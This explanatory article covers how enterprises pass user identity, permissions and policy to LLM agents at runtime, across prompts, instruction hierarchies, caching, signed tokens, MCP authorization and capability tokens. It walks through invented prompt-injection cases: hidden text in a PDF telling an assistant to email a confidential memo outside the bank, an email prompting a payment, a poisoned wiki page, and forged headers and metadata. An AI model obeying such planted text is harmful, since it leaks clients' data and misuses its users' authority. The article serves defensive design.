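# Runtime context injection and per-request permissions for LLM agents in regulated enterprises: how it works and where it fails

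## What an agent must be told about each request

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, chooses actions such as searching a database, opening a document or sending a message, and other software carries them out. Suppose a bank, hospital or public agency lets an agent work on its records and answers to a regulator for who sees them. With every request, it has to tell the agent facts that the model did not learn in training, such as who is asking, which rules apply and how sensitive the data is. These facts make up the runtime context. A per-request permission is a decision, made anew for each request, about what the user may see or do.

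The following example is invented. A credit analyst at a bank asks an assistant to summarise a client's loan file and email the summary to a colleague. The client is a shipping firm. Its file holds the firm's accounts, an internal memo that estimates how likely the firm is to default, and a valuation of its ships, which an outside surveyor sent in as a PDF. Someone who had worked at the bank for a year would handle this without a second thought. The assistant starts with none of that background, and other systems have to supply:

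- who is asking, which the bank's login system establishes;
- her role, credit analyst, which the staff directory records;
- the client files assigned to her, and whether the shipping firm's is among them;
- the policy on outside email, which at this bank lets staff send client material to addresses inside the bank and nowhere else;
- the labels on the documents (the default memo carries the mark "confidential", the accounts do not);
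- whether any of this changed today. Her manager may have moved the client to another team at eleven o'clock.

### What the model reads and what other software does

A language model takes in one sequence of text, cut into short pieces called tokens, and computes which token is likely to come next. (These are unrelated to access tokens, the credentials a service uses to check who is calling and what the caller may do.) *Chain-of-Authorization* (2026), a proposal for building permission checks into a model's own reasoning, describes the input as a single sequence containing the user's prompt, outside context and the available tools. The output is either an answer or a decision to call a tool. So the analyst's request, the bank's email policy and the surveyor's PDF all reach the model in the same sequence. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), quoted in ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent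 warning over growing AI prompt injection risks*, says that a model makes no distinction between data and instructions, and that "there is only ever 'next token'".

An agent can also call tools. The model writes a short structured request, such as the name of the email tool with a recipient and a body, and a separate program reads the request and runs it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) defines a tool invocation as any request made through the model that causes an outside system to read, write, send or otherwise act on information. Opening the loan file therefore needs permission just as sending the email does, though the consequences differ. After the model writes a request, software can still refuse it before the program runs it.

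### Why permissions stay out of the weights

Permissions are poorly suited to being stored in a model's weights, the numbers, usually billions of them, that training adjusts and that stay fixed while the model is in use. A bank could in principle train its staff's permissions into the weights, but permissions differ from user to user, while everyone at the bank shares one set of weights. Permissions also change daily, and retraining the model whenever a manager reassigns a client would be impractical. Finally, they must be revocable, and weights contain no entry that an administrator can delete. On the related problem of withdrawing data, *AdapterSwap* (Fleshman, Khan and colleagues, 2024) notes that existing models offer no way to remove everything learned from a single training example without retraining the whole model.

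In *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations*, Almheiri, Kongrat and colleagues (2025) made up two organisations of twenty roles each and fine-tuned language models on a few thousand examples to grant or deny each request according to the role that came with it. On one dataset, the most accurate model, a small text classifier, decided correctly 90% of the time but granted about 19% of the requests it should have refused. On a second dataset, of synthetic office requests, the most accurate model reached 89% and wrongly granted about 25%. These two models should have refused every request with a slightly garbled role code, such as "01.02" in place of "1.2", but they refused only 49% and 32% of them. The largest models in the study had eight billion parameters, so a current frontier model might well do better. However, the study did not address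 how to add or change a role after training, and a larger model does not help with that.

Other designs split the confidential knowledge into separate pieces and control access to each one. An adapter is a small set of extra weights attached to an unchanged base model. Fleshman and colleagues train one or more adapters for each access group, and at each query their software excludes the adapters that the user's permissions do not cover. This withholds knowledge. Blocking the adapter that had learned a group of documents raised one model's perplexity (a measure of how poorly it predicts a text) on those documents from 2.4 to 15.2. Deleting a document means retraining only the adapter that learned it.

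*Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (Shaaban and Elmahallawy, 2026) uses a secret key at the very start of the prompt to select an adapter. A valid key activates an adapter trained on the raw data. Without a valid key, the request goes to an adapter trained on a version with the personal details masked or otherwise protected. The selection depends only on the first position in the prompt, which a model of this type computes without reference to anything later, so nothing a user types afterwards can change it. This is a stronger guarantee than any instruction in a prompt can provide, and it adds less than 4% to response time. However, each access tier needs its own training, and anyone who steals a valid key can use the adapter trained on raw data until the organisation revokes the key. The design also does not address misuse by authorized insiders.

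The main obstacle is the number of tiers. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the computing and maintenance burden of role-specific parameters as substantial and growing with the number of roles, and *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (2026) calls distributing such parameters securely impractical when there are many tiers. A hospital with a clinical tier and a finance tier might manage, but at the bank each analyst has her own client list, which changes weekly, so tiers would have to be nearly as narrow as a single client. Whatever the number of tiers, ordinary software would still have to establish who is asking before it picked an adapter or released a key.

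### The vocabulary of access control

Organisations have controlled access to records for decades, and the same concepts apply to agents. *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations* (Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues, 2014), published by the US standards institute NIST, separates authentication from authorization. Authentication verifies that someone is entitled to the identity they present. Authorization is the decision to permit or deny that person access to something. The analyst's login gives the bank good grounds to believe it is her, but the bank still has to decide whether she may open the shipping firm's file. Surapani and colleagues point out that a valid login for an agent also doesn't show that the agent may act for this person on this task.

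One way to decide whether to allow a request is to use an access control list, which names, for each file, the people who may open it and what they may do with it. The owner sets these permissions in advance, and they stand until somebody changes them. Hu and colleagues warn that users accumulate privileges over the years if nobody removes old entries.

Role-based access control attaches permissions to jobs and assigns people to those jobs, so that every credit analyst may, for instance, read loan files. This is far easier to administer, but it is too coarse for the example, since the analyst should see only her own clients' files. The bank could create a role for every client, but this tends to produce too many roles to manage easily, a problem practitioners call "role explosion".

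Attribute-based access control decides each request when it is made, by comparing attributes of the user, the file, the action and the surrounding conditions (time, location, current threat level) with a written policy. For the loan file, the policy might let a credit analyst open a file if the client is on her list, and email its contents if the recipient's address belongs to the bank. When the manager moves the client off her list at eleven, the analyst's next request fails without anyone editing the rule. This approach fits per-request permissions best, but it is only as reliable as the attributes it receives. Surapani and colleagues describe the case in which no reliable system can supply the purpose of a request or the sensitivity of a document. The check then either refuses too many requests or relies on attributes produced by the language model it is meant to govern.

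Least privilege is the principle that a person or program should have only the authority its current task needs. For the assistant, this means permission to read one file and write to one address until the job is done. Surapani and colleagues apply the principle to which tools an agent can see, whether it needs a tool at the current step, which file or recipient it can use, how much data it gets back, and what authority it passes on to a helper agent. They explain that developers often ignore the principle because agents are useful for their flexibility, and the easy way to keep an agent flexible is to give it broad access at the start.

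### The confused deputy and prompt injection

Broad access creates an old problem, which Hardy described in *The Confused Deputy* in 1988 with a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Tymshare's compiler, the program that translates users' code, had permission to write in its own directory, which held its usage statistics and also the company's billing file. A user who had learned the billing file's name told the compiler to write debugging output to that file. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had permission to write there, and the output overwrote the billing records. Hardy argued that the compiler held authority "stemming from two sources", its own and the user's, and had no way to keep them apart.

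A program becomes a confused deputy when someone causes it to use permissions that they lack. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines this failure for agents using *R*, the set of permitted pairs of a party and a resource. The failure occurs when an action reaches a resource for which (agent, resource) is in *R* but (user, resource) is not. Suppose the bank has given its assistant a single account that can open every loan file, and the analyst asks for the file of another team's client. The file server releases the file because the assistant's account is valid. This can happen without an attack, for example if the analyst picks the wrong client from a menu.

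Prompt injection can exploit the same powers. It is text in a document, message or tool result that makes a model act on instructions its user never gave. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes the problem this way: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." For example, the surveyor's PDF might contain white text on a white page telling the assistant to send the default memo to an outside address as well. The analyst is entitled to read the file, so she passes a check on her permission to open it, even though the writer of the hidden text is borrowing authority.

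Surapani and colleagues describe a longer version. A user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one of the messages contains a request for a payment. The agent passes the payment request to a second agent that handles finance, but doesn't pass on the restriction that the task is read-only. The payment service receives a valid credential and pays. It can confirm which program made the call, but it has no way to detect that a stranger's email prompted it.

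Tymshare partly fixed its compiler by adding a system call that let the program state whose authority it was using. A language model has no equivalent, since text from both parties it serves arrives in the same sequence. This is roughly why NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* calls models "inherently confusable" deputies and argues that, unlike in the classical case, no mitigation will remove the risk. It advises reducing the likelihood and the damage, and reconsidering the use if the system cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

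### Stated and enforced permissions

The bank can impose its email policy in two ways. It can include an instruction in the text the model reads that client material must not leave the bank. This is a stated permission, and it works only if the model follows it. Or the bank can have its mail software reject any recipient address that isn't the bank's own. This is an enforced permission, which software outside the model checks and which lets that software refuse an action whatever the model has written. The place where the software allows or refuses a tool call or a data access is an enforcement point.

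Surapani and colleagues argue that a prompt is not an enforcement point because a model's compliance is only probabilistic, nobody can verify its behaviour against every hostile input, and auditors get no record of a policy decision to examine. They accept that training models to prioritize trusted instructions makes unauthorized proposals rarer, and would keep it as a first filter before the real checks. Their paper is a narrative review of 89 sources, so the argument rests on principles of security design rather than measurement, but it is hard to fault as a matter of design.

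However, *Permit* (2026) observes that controls enforced outside the model typically work on whole documents or fields and guarantee little about how the model uses what they let through. Suppose the analyst may read the default memo but her colleague may not. The file server correctly releases the memo to the analyst's agent, and the mail software correctly accepts the colleague's address. Whether the emailed summary repeats the memo's estimate then depends on how the model responds to a sentence in the prompt, unless another check compares the memo's sensitivity label with the colleague's clearance before the email goes out.

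This arrangement can fail in three ways. The model may not follow a permission stated in its prompt, and may send the summary to an outside address although the prompt forbids it. Someone may supply forged metadata, meaning text or fields that contain a false claim about a role, source, approval or permission. For example, someone could add a line to the surveyor's PDF claiming that the compliance department has cleared the memo for release. Finally, a permission may become outdated or get lost during a task. For example, the assistant may look up the analyst's client list at ten and send the email at noon, although her manager took the client away from her at eleven.

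## How permissions and policies are written into the prompt

The bank's application writes the stated permissions into the prompt as ordinary text each time it calls the model. It starts from a template, which is a fixed text with named gaps. For the analyst's request, the template describes the assistant's job and the bank's email policy, and has gaps for her role, her clients and the time.

When she logs in, the application opens a session, a record that ties her later requests to that login. It uses the session to look her up in the staff directory and fills the gaps in the prompt with what it finds. It then adds the request she typed and sends the prompt to the model, which responds with a call to the file tool. The application runs the call, adds the documents to the end of the prompt and sends it to the model again.

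The table below shows that second prompt. The contents are invented, but the parts follow the order in OpenAI's documentation on prompt caching.

| Part | Message role | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's instructions | system | Text from OpenAI, which the bank may never see |
| Tool list | none (the application supplies it) | Open a file (needs a file name). Send an email (needs a recipient and a body). |
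| Policy text | developer | Help bank staff with client files. Send client material only to addresses inside the bank. Do not give confidential figures to colleagues who lack access to them. |
| Session values | developer | Role: credit analyst. Clients at 10:00: the shipping firm, a port operator, a fish wholesaler. |
| Request | user | Summarise the shipping firm's loan file and email the summary to a named colleague. |
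| Tool call | assistant | Open the shipping firm's loan file. |
| Documents | tool | Accounts (no label). Default memo (label: confidential). Valuation of ships, from an outside surveyor (no label). |

The analyst can't change the session values by typing, although she can still claim different ones further down the prompt. The policy text forbids giving confidential figures to colleagues without access, but the prompt doesn't include this colleague's permissions. Even a perfectly obedient model can't apply the rule without them, so the application would have to look up the colleague too.

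### Message roles

These parts have to become one sequence of tokens. Software called a chat template combines them and adds special tokens, which are entries in the model's vocabulary that the developer reserves for structure. These tokens surround each message and mark where it starts, which role it has and where it ends. The developer fine-tunes the model on conversations in this format, and the set of roles is fixed from then on.

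OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how it wants its models to behave, lists five message roles. System messages come from OpenAI, and developer messages come from whoever built the application, in this case the bank. User messages contain what the end user types, assistant messages contain the model's output, and tool messages contain the results of programs. The application, not the model, sets the role of each message. According to OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2024), the developer role was formerly called "system", so the "system message" that older guides recommend for company rules is usually what OpenAI now calls a developer message.

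The user role isn't limited to messages from users, since OpenAI also describes it as a catch-all for data that an application passes to the model. A role identifies the channel a message came through, and every employee of the bank uses the same channel. The model can therefore distinguish a credit analyst from a cashier only by the line of session values.

### Which instructions prevail

OpenAI trains its models to follow an instruction hierarchy, the rule that instructions from more trusted sources prevail when instructions conflict. OpenAI's 2025 text sets out these levels, from the highest down:

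- Root: rules in the Model Spec that no message can override.
- System: rules that only OpenAI can set, in the Model Spec or in system messages.
- Developer: instructions in developer messages, plus some defaults that a developer can explicitly override.
- User: instructions in user messages, plus defaults that a user or developer can explicitly override.
- Guideline: weaker defaults, which context alone can override.
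- No authority: tool results, the model's own earlier messages, and quoted or untrusted text inside any message.

The bank can therefore write instructions at the developer and user levels and change the defaults at the developer level and below. It can't change root or system rules.

Suppose the analyst in the example asks the assistant to send the summary to her private email address. Her request has user authority and the email policy has developer authority, so the model should refuse. The surveyor's hidden sentence arrives in a tool message and has no authority, so the model should ignore it.

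These outcomes depend on where the application puts each piece of text. Plain text in a user message counts as the user's instruction, so if the application pastes the surveyor's report there without quotation marks, the hidden sentence gains the analyst's authority. (OpenAI asks the model to check with the user when the origin of an instruction is unclear, which may or may not prevent this.) Permissions belong in a developer message because a later instruction replaces an earlier one at the same level. If the client list were in a user message, as data, the analyst could override it by typing that she now covers a steelmaker as well.

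Tool results have no authority by default, even when the tool is the bank's own staff directory. If the directory returns a note that the analyst may no longer open a file, the model has to obey the note only if a developer instruction delegates authority to the directory. Delegation has its own risk. In an example from OpenAI, a user tells the assistant to follow the security procedures on a company wiki page, but an attacker has added an instruction to disable two-factor authentication. The assistant should stop and ask, even though the user delegated authority to that page.

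OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), OpenAI sets the limits, developers direct their applications within those limits, and users direct the work within what OpenAI and the developers allow. The blogger thezvi compared the new text with the old one in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the hierarchy "fundamentally unchanged", but noted several changes that affect agents. OpenAI moved the rule on controlling side effects, such as sending emails, from root level to user level, where an explicit instruction can override it. OpenAI also added a passage that prohibits the model from getting around a prohibition by delegating the forbidden action.

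Another addition covers facts the model finds while using its tools. In OpenAI's example, an agent ordering a meal finds the user's peanut allergy in an old order confirmation, and it should ask her before telling the new restaurant. The default memo raises a similar problem, because the assistant is allowed to read it but might not be allowed to share it.

The Model Spec applies only to OpenAI's models. thezvi contrasts its rules with the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's corresponding document, the Claude Constitution. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully behave as the Model Spec describes.

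### Markings inside a message

Message roles are too coarse to rank much of what a company writes into a prompt. The compliance department, the credit team and the maker of the email tool may each have written a sentence in the same developer message, and all those sentences have equal authority.

A prompt can show where text came from with a prefix, such as "From compliance:" at the start of a line, or with a tagged block, which puts a label before and after a passage. The prefix is simpler, but a tagged block helps with long documents, such as a surveyor's report, because the model can tell where the text begins and ends. Neither method determines which sentence prevails when two conflict.

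Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents*, propose a marking that does, which they call a Privilege Prompt Interface. Software wraps each instruction in a tag that contains a number, and puts a general instruction at the front that explains how to compare the numbers. In their notation, a prompt made of instructions *I*₁ to *I*ₙ with privilege values *v*₁ to *v*ₙ becomes

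*x*′ = *M* ∘ *f*(*I*₁, *v*₁) ∘ *f*(*I*₂, *v*₂) ∘ … ∘ *f*(*I*ₙ, *v*ₙ)

where *M* is the general instruction, *f* adds the tag and ∘ means joining texts end to end. In the ordinal form the values are ranks (1, 2, 3 and so on) and the lower number wins. In the scalar form they can be any numbers and the higher one wins.

Suppose the bank's developer message contains three tagged instructions:

| Source | Instruction | Ordinal | Scalar |
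|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance | Leave figures from confidential documents out of emails. | 1 | 80 |
| Credit team | State the estimated risk of default in every summary. | 2 | 40 |
| Email tool | Keep messages under 200 words. | 3 | 20 |

The estimate appears only in the confidential memo, and the summary will go out by email, so the model can't obey both compliance and the credit team. Compliance's instruction takes priority under both forms, because its privilege value is 1 against 2 in the ordinal form, where lower ranks higher, and 80 against 40 in the scalar form, where higher ranks higher. The length limit has the lowest privilege but conflicts with neither instruction, so it still applies. The summary should be under 200 words and leave out the estimate.

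If compliance and the credit team both had rank 1, the ordinal rule would favour whichever instruction came later in the prompt. The order of the instructions in the template would then determine whether the estimate left the bank's files.

Rules are easier to add in the scalar form. If the head of credit issues an instruction that should rank between compliance and the credit team, the application can give it 60. In the ordinal form, no whole number falls between 1 and 2, so the application would have to renumber the rest. The size of the gap between two values has no meaning in either form.

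In this design, the application, never the end user, assigns the values, for example from the sender's role or a file's location. The tags work only within a message role, so if the analyst typed a tag with rank 1 into her own message, it would not outrank the bank's developer message. Zhang and colleagues leave attacks with forged tags to future work, but they found that current models often follow the wrong instruction when instructions conflict, even without an attack.

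A more basic limit is that the numbers rank instructions but don't define who may see what. Assigning a high privilege to the sentence "analysts may open only their own clients' files" gives it priority over other instructions, but the model still needs the right client list to apply it.

### Policies written for a second model

The bank can also give its policy to a separate model that only checks the first model's inputs and outputs. Someone then has to turn the policy into a prompt for the checker. *Policy-as-Prompt* (Kholkar and Ahuja, 2025) automates most of that work, starting from documents that software teams already write, such as product requirements, technical designs and code.

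A language model first picks out the sentences in the documents that set security rules or limits on data. It sorts them by whether they cover acceptable inputs, unacceptable inputs, acceptable outputs or unacceptable outputs, and a second model checks the sorting. The system then attaches examples from the documents to each rule, producing a policy tree in which every rule links to its source. Software converts the tree into a list of rules with complying and violating examples, then inserts the list into the prompts for two models, one that classifies inputs and one that audits outputs. Security engineers approve the prompts, reject them or ask for changes.

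The checker receives the rules, the examples and the text to judge. It returns a verdict and a short reason in a fixed format, and ordinary software then allows the text, blocks it or raises an alert. In a human-resources application, for instance, "Update my address on Workday" passes, but a message containing an actual street address doesn't because it includes unanonymised personal data.

The design documents describe the application but not its current user. A checker at the bank could classify "open the shipping firm's file" as a normal request for a credit assistant, but it could not determine whether the firm is on this analyst's list unless the application added the list to the checker's input.

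Kholkar and Ahuja tested the method on two internal applications, one for human resources and one for a security operations centre, with 100 inputs and 100 outputs for each. The best checker, GPT-4o, judged 73% of inputs and 71% of outputs correctly in the human resources application, and 70% and 68% in the security application. The smallest model, with about a billion parameters, judged between 32% and 42% correctly. These figures don't separate wrongly blocked texts from wrongly allowed ones. Kholkar and Ahuja consider this good enough for a first line of defence that passes doubtful cases to people. That seems fair, but a check that is wrong more than a quarter of the time can't be the only one. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a current model would probably do better.

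The extraction step did worse. The best model, o1, found 53% of the rules that security engineers had identified for the human-resources application and 19% for the other. For a bank, this is a bigger concern than the checker's accuracy, because the checker can't apply a rule that is missing from the tree, and a reviewer is more likely to notice a badly worded rule in a tidy draft than a missing one.

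This kind of checker falls between a stated permission and an enforced one, because a model reads text to decide whether to refuse, and software then carries out any refusal.

### Where changing permissions go

Where a permission appears in the prompt affects what the bank pays, because of prompt caching. A model computes an intermediate state for every token in the prompt and uses those states to produce its answer. The provider can save the states and, if the next prompt begins with the same tokens, reuse them and compute only the rest.

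On OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and later models, saving the beginning of a prompt to the cache costs 1.25 times the normal input price, and reusing it costs a tenth of the normal price or less. If one request saves a long opening text and nine more reuse it, the text costs at most 1.25 + 9 × 0.1 = 2.15 times the normal price of processing it once, compared with 10 times without the cache.

The match has to be exact from the first token. If the bank's template opened with the analyst's name and the time, no other employee's request could reuse anything after them. OpenAI's *Prompt Caching 201* recommends putting instructions and tool definitions first and session data at the end, and AWS's *Prompt caching for faster model inference* gives the same advice for models on Amazon Bedrock. The bank's general policy therefore goes at the top, where every employee's requests can reuse it, and the analyst's client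 list goes further down.

The easiest option is for the application to write the permission list once, at the end of the first developer message. However, that message doesn't change when permissions do. If permissions change at eleven, the prompt at noon will still contain the ten o'clock list, with nothing to indicate the change. In a long conversation, the list may also disappear if compaction replaces the early messages with a summary that omits it.

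The application could instead add a new developer message whenever the list changes. This preserves the cache because earlier messages stay unchanged, as OpenAI advises. The prompt then contains both the old and new lists. Under the Model Spec, the new list replaces the old one, but the model has to apply that rule correctly each time.

OpenAI's interface also has a field for instructions that apply only to the current request. On models from GPT-6.2 onward, OpenAI places this text after the rest of the input, so changing it doesn't invalidate the cache. The bank pays the full input price for the text each time the application sends it. This is probably the best of the three places for a client list, because the application has to resend the list with every request and can look up the current version each time. If a bug leaves the field empty, the model gets no list at all, so the policy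 text should include an instruction to refuse when the list is missing.

If the application edits the permissions list, the cache no longer matches from that point on and the model processes the new text, so the cache does not itself preserve old permissions. The risk is that developers may leave early text unchanged because cached text is cheaper to process.

Caching can also leak information within an organisation. A user who submits guesses and watches for cache hits may learn whether a colleague recently sent the same text. OpenAI does not share caches between organisations, and it suggests giving each user a separate cache key to help prevent this probing. The bank would want to do this if its cached text includes client names.

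For each request, the application can also specify which of the listed tools the model may call, again without changing the cached tool list. After the reassignment at eleven, the bank could switch off the file tool for the analyst's next request, but this would also block her from the files of clients she still has.

### Context that the model never reads

Tools need some facts that the model doesn't. The file tool has to pass the analyst's staff number to the file server, which uses it to check her client list and decide access. If the bank wrote the number into the prompt for the model to copy into each tool call, the model might copy it wrongly, or might replace it with a manager's number after reading a hidden instruction in the surveyor's PDF.

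Agent frameworks, the software libraries that connect models to tools, can avoid this by describing in the prompt only the tool inputs that the model should fill in, such as the file name. The function that runs also takes the staff number, which the framework gets from the session. A service that several companies share can handle its tenant identifier, the code that determines whose data a request may reach, in the same way.

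At noon, the model writes a request to open the shipping firm's file, and the framework adds the analyst's staff number, which the model never handles and so cannot change. The file server looks up her current clients and denies the request, although the prompt still contains the ten o'clock list.

This protects only the hidden value. The model still chooses the file, the recipient and the wording of the email, and whatever the tool returns goes into the prompt. The tool also has to use the value to check whether the user may open the file. If it only logs the value and opens the file with the assistant's own account, the bank has a confused deputy problem, in which users can get files through the assistant that they aren't allowed to open themselves. The log would record this but not prevent it.

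Some permissions belong in both the prompt and the software, because a model given no information about its permissions would keep proposing steps that the software then refused. For tasks with several steps, OpenAI's 2025 text recommends a structured record of what the agent may do, with fields for the allowed tools, the deadline, the maximum cost and any limits on particular tools. The model can use the record to plan, and the platform can check each action against it. For the loan file, the record might allow two tools and one recipient until noon.

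## How permissions travel outside the model: headers, tokens and policy checks

The analyst signs in once, in her browser. Her request to email the summary then passes through a gateway, the assistant's application and a tool server before it reaches the mail service, and any of the three could attach the wrong name to it. The mail service therefore needs a way to check who is asking and what she has allowed.

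### Identity headers

A gateway is a server that receives every request to an organisation's internal services before those services do. The bank's gateway checks the analyst's login, looks up her staff number and adds it to each request as a header, a named line of text at the top of a web request, such as "X-Staff-Number: 4471". The assistant's application reads the header and treats the request as hers.

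Passing a user's staff number in a header takes little work, because the services behind the gateway don't need any login code. But a header is plain text, and any program can write one. A cashier could sign in as himself and add a header with an analyst's staff number to his own request. If the gateway adds his real number without deleting the header he wrote, the application receives two staff numbers, and which one it uses depends on its software.

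The gateway therefore has to delete every incoming copy of the header before it adds its own. It should also delete close variants, since some web software treats hyphens and underscores in header names as the same character. The application must also accept connections only from the gateway, or the cashier could bypass it and send the forged header directly.

Even then, every service behind the gateway, including the assistant, can claim any identity. If the assistant has a general tool for making web requests and the model can fill in the headers, hidden text in the surveyor's PDF could lead it to send a request under a manager's number.

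### What a signature adds

A signed token lets the receiving service check the claim for itself. The usual format is the JSON Web Token, a short list of named fields, called claims, followed by a signature. The bank's login server computes the signature from the claims with a private key that no other program has. Any service can verify the signature with the matching public key. If the cashier changes the staff number, the signature no longer matches and the service rejects the token.

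Besides the user's identity, four claims do most of the work:

- The issuer is the server that signed the token. A service accepts tokens only from issuers it has been set up to trust.
- The audience is the service the token is meant for. The mail service should reject a token meant for the file server.
- The expiry is the time after which every service should refuse the token.
- The scope lists what the holder may do, such as "mail.send".

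Signing a token doesn't hide its claims or prove that the program presenting it is the one that received it. Most access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who has a copy, so they should stay out of the prompt, where hidden instructions could cause the model to repeat them. Some standards tie a token to a key held by its rightful user, which makes a copy useless without that key.

A token's claims list the permissions that applied when it was signed. If the login server writes an analyst's client list into a token at ten and the analyst is taken off a shipping firm's account at eleven, the token still lists that firm at noon. Catching changes made during a task therefore requires a short expiry or a fresh lookup.

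### Exchanging the analyst's token

After sign-in, the assistant's application holds a token that identifies the analyst as the user and the application as the audience. The mail service should reject this token because it has the wrong audience. If the assistant used its own account instead, it could become a confused deputy.

OAuth, a family of standards that let a program call a service for a user without her password, offers a way out. RFC 8693, which the Internet Engineering Task Force published in 2020, describes how to trade one token for another:

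1. The application sends a request to the bank's authorization server, the server that issues access tokens. It includes the analyst's token (the "subject token") and the assistant's own token (the "actor token"), and asks for permission to send mail through the mail service.
2. The authorization server verifies both tokens.
3. It decides whether this assistant may act for this analyst at the mail service. The standard leaves the decision to the bank's policy, although the analyst's token can include a claim that names who may act for her.
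4. It issues a new token for the mail service.
5. The application sends the email request with the new token. The mail service checks the token and records both names in its log.

The new token might contain these claims:

| Claim | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| iss | bank-login | The server that issued the token |
| sub | analyst-4471 | The person the request is for |
| act | credit-assistant | The program acting for her |
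| aud | mail-service | The only service that should accept it |
| scope | mail.send | What it permits |
| exp | 12:05 | When it stops working |

(Real tokens give the time in seconds since 1970, and the "act" claim is itself a small record.) Without the "act" claim, the analyst would appear to have sent the email herself. The standard calls this impersonation and allows it, but an auditor at the bank would have trouble telling her actions from the assistant's.

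If the assistant passes the job to a helper agent, another exchange can produce a token that lists the helper as the current actor and the assistant as an earlier one. Under the standard, earlier actors are included only for information, so the mail service must base its decision on the token's top-level claims and the current actor.

The token exchange standard does not require the new token to be narrower than the old one. *Delegation Without Trust* compares nine standards and designs, and rates token exchange as good at recording who delegated to whom, only partly able to limit the permissions passed on, and unable by itself to stop someone from using a stolen token.

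### Permission for one action on one resource

The scope "mail.send" covers any email to anyone. RFC 9396, a 2023 standard for rich authorization requests, lets the application describe what it needs in more detail. For the summary, it could send the authorization server this record:

```
{
  "type": "client_email",
  "actions": ["send"],
  "identifier": "shipping-firm-summary",
  "recipient": "colleague-2210"
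}
```

The standard requires a type and defines some common fields, including "actions" and "identifier". The bank would define the "recipient" field itself. The authorization server can show the details to the analyst for approval and then put them in the token. If the assistant tries to send the summary to an outside address, the mail service can compare that address with the recipient in the token and refuse to send it.

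This helps only if the record contains the right value. If the model fills in the recipient after reading the surveyor's PDF, the token may contain the attacker's address, and the mail service will accept it. The application should take the recipient from the analyst's own request or from a form she fills in. The bank also has to define a record type for each kind of action and program each service to check it. This is probably worth doing for emails and payments before routine reads.

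### What the Model Context Protocol requires

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard interface between agents and outside services. An MCP server offers tools, such as one for sending email, and an MCP client inside the agent's application calls them. Tabata (2026) points out in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* that a typical deployment involves more than a user and an application, and may cross organisational boundaries. A token meant for one server can therefore easily end up at another.

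Authorization is optional in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), according to the protocol's *Authorization* (2026). Implementations that support authorization and communicate over the web should follow the specification, while a tool server that runs as a local program should take its credentials from its environment. The 28 July 2026 revision was current as of September, according to WorkOS's *What is MCP authorization?* (2026).

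Suppose the bank's email server supports it. The assistant's first call arrives without a token. The server refuses the call and replies with the location of its authorization details and, ideally, the scope the call needs. The client then opens the authorization server's page in the analyst's browser, where she approves the access. The client must name the email server when it requests the token and send the token with every later request to that server. The email server must reject any token that the authorization server didn't issue specifically for it.

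If the scope is too narrow, the email server should list what is missing so that the client can request a wider token. The specification advises clients to request the new scopes together with the ones they requested before, so that they don't lose permissions. This fits poorly with least privilege, because an assistant that needed to send one email could still have that permission hours later, unless the authorization server removes it.

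The email server may be only a thin layer in front of the bank's mail service, and forwarding the analyst's token would be the easiest way to connect them. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) prohibits this. The email server must use a separate token issued by the mail service's authorization server, and token exchange is one way to obtain it. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* (2025) already described the ban, and explains that the downstream service might accept a forwarded token as if it belonged to the MCP server, or as if the MCP server had already checked it.

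The July revision also removed sessions from the protocol, which Model Context Protocol (2026) lists as a major change. A server that needs to keep data between calls now gives the client a handle, a short reference that the client sends back as an ordinary tool argument. The model normally writes those arguments, so hidden text in its input might lead it to supply another user's handle. The server should check that the handle belongs to the person named in the token.

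Many servers fall short of the specification. *Delegation Without Trust* cites a study by Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), which found that more than 40% of 7,973 live remote MCP servers exposed tools without any authentication. They also tested 119 servers with OAuth and found at least one flaw in each. A bank's internal servers may be better, but the bank can't assume that a server is safe just because it supports MCP.

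### Capability tokens

Even a correct MCP token usually covers many calls. *AGENTCAP* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) instead issues a capability token, a credential that carries permission for a specific action, for each tool call. The model proposes a call, a policy engine (a program that applies written rules) decides whether to allow it, and a gateway checks the resulting token just before the tool runs.

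An AgentCap token specifies the agent, the action, the resource, the expiry and a budget, which is Suresh and Gao's term for the number of calls it allows. The token for the email might let the credit assistant send once through the bank's outgoing mail and expire after 30 seconds. The token also contains the session, the declared purpose and a link to the audit record. The engine signs it, and the gateway counts the calls.

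The policy can also restrict where an argument comes from. If an email's recipient is a protected argument, it must appear in the analyst's request or another trusted source, so an address that appears only in the surveyor's PDF fails the check. The declared purpose offers less protection because the model supplies it, and a model under an attacker's influence can declare a permitted purpose.

When one agent passes a token to another, the new token may only narrow. Write *a* for the action, *r* for the resource, *b* for the call budget, *e* for the expiry and *d* for the number of further hand-offs allowed, with a prime (′) for the new token's values. The rule is then

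*a*′ = *a*, *r*′ = *r*, *b*′ ≤ *b*, *e*′ ≤ *e*, *d*′ < *d*

Suppose the assistant's token allows three calls and two hand-offs and expires at 12:05. A helper could receive a token that allows two calls and one hand-off and expires at 12:02, but not one that allows four calls or expires at 12:10. The chain has to end because *d*, the number of hand-offs left, falls each time.

The rule has gaps. The resource must stay the same, so an agent with permission to read a whole folder can't pass on permission to read just one document in it. The rule also compares each new token only with its parent, so two helpers with three calls each could make six calls between them unless the gateway counts their calls against the assistant's budget.

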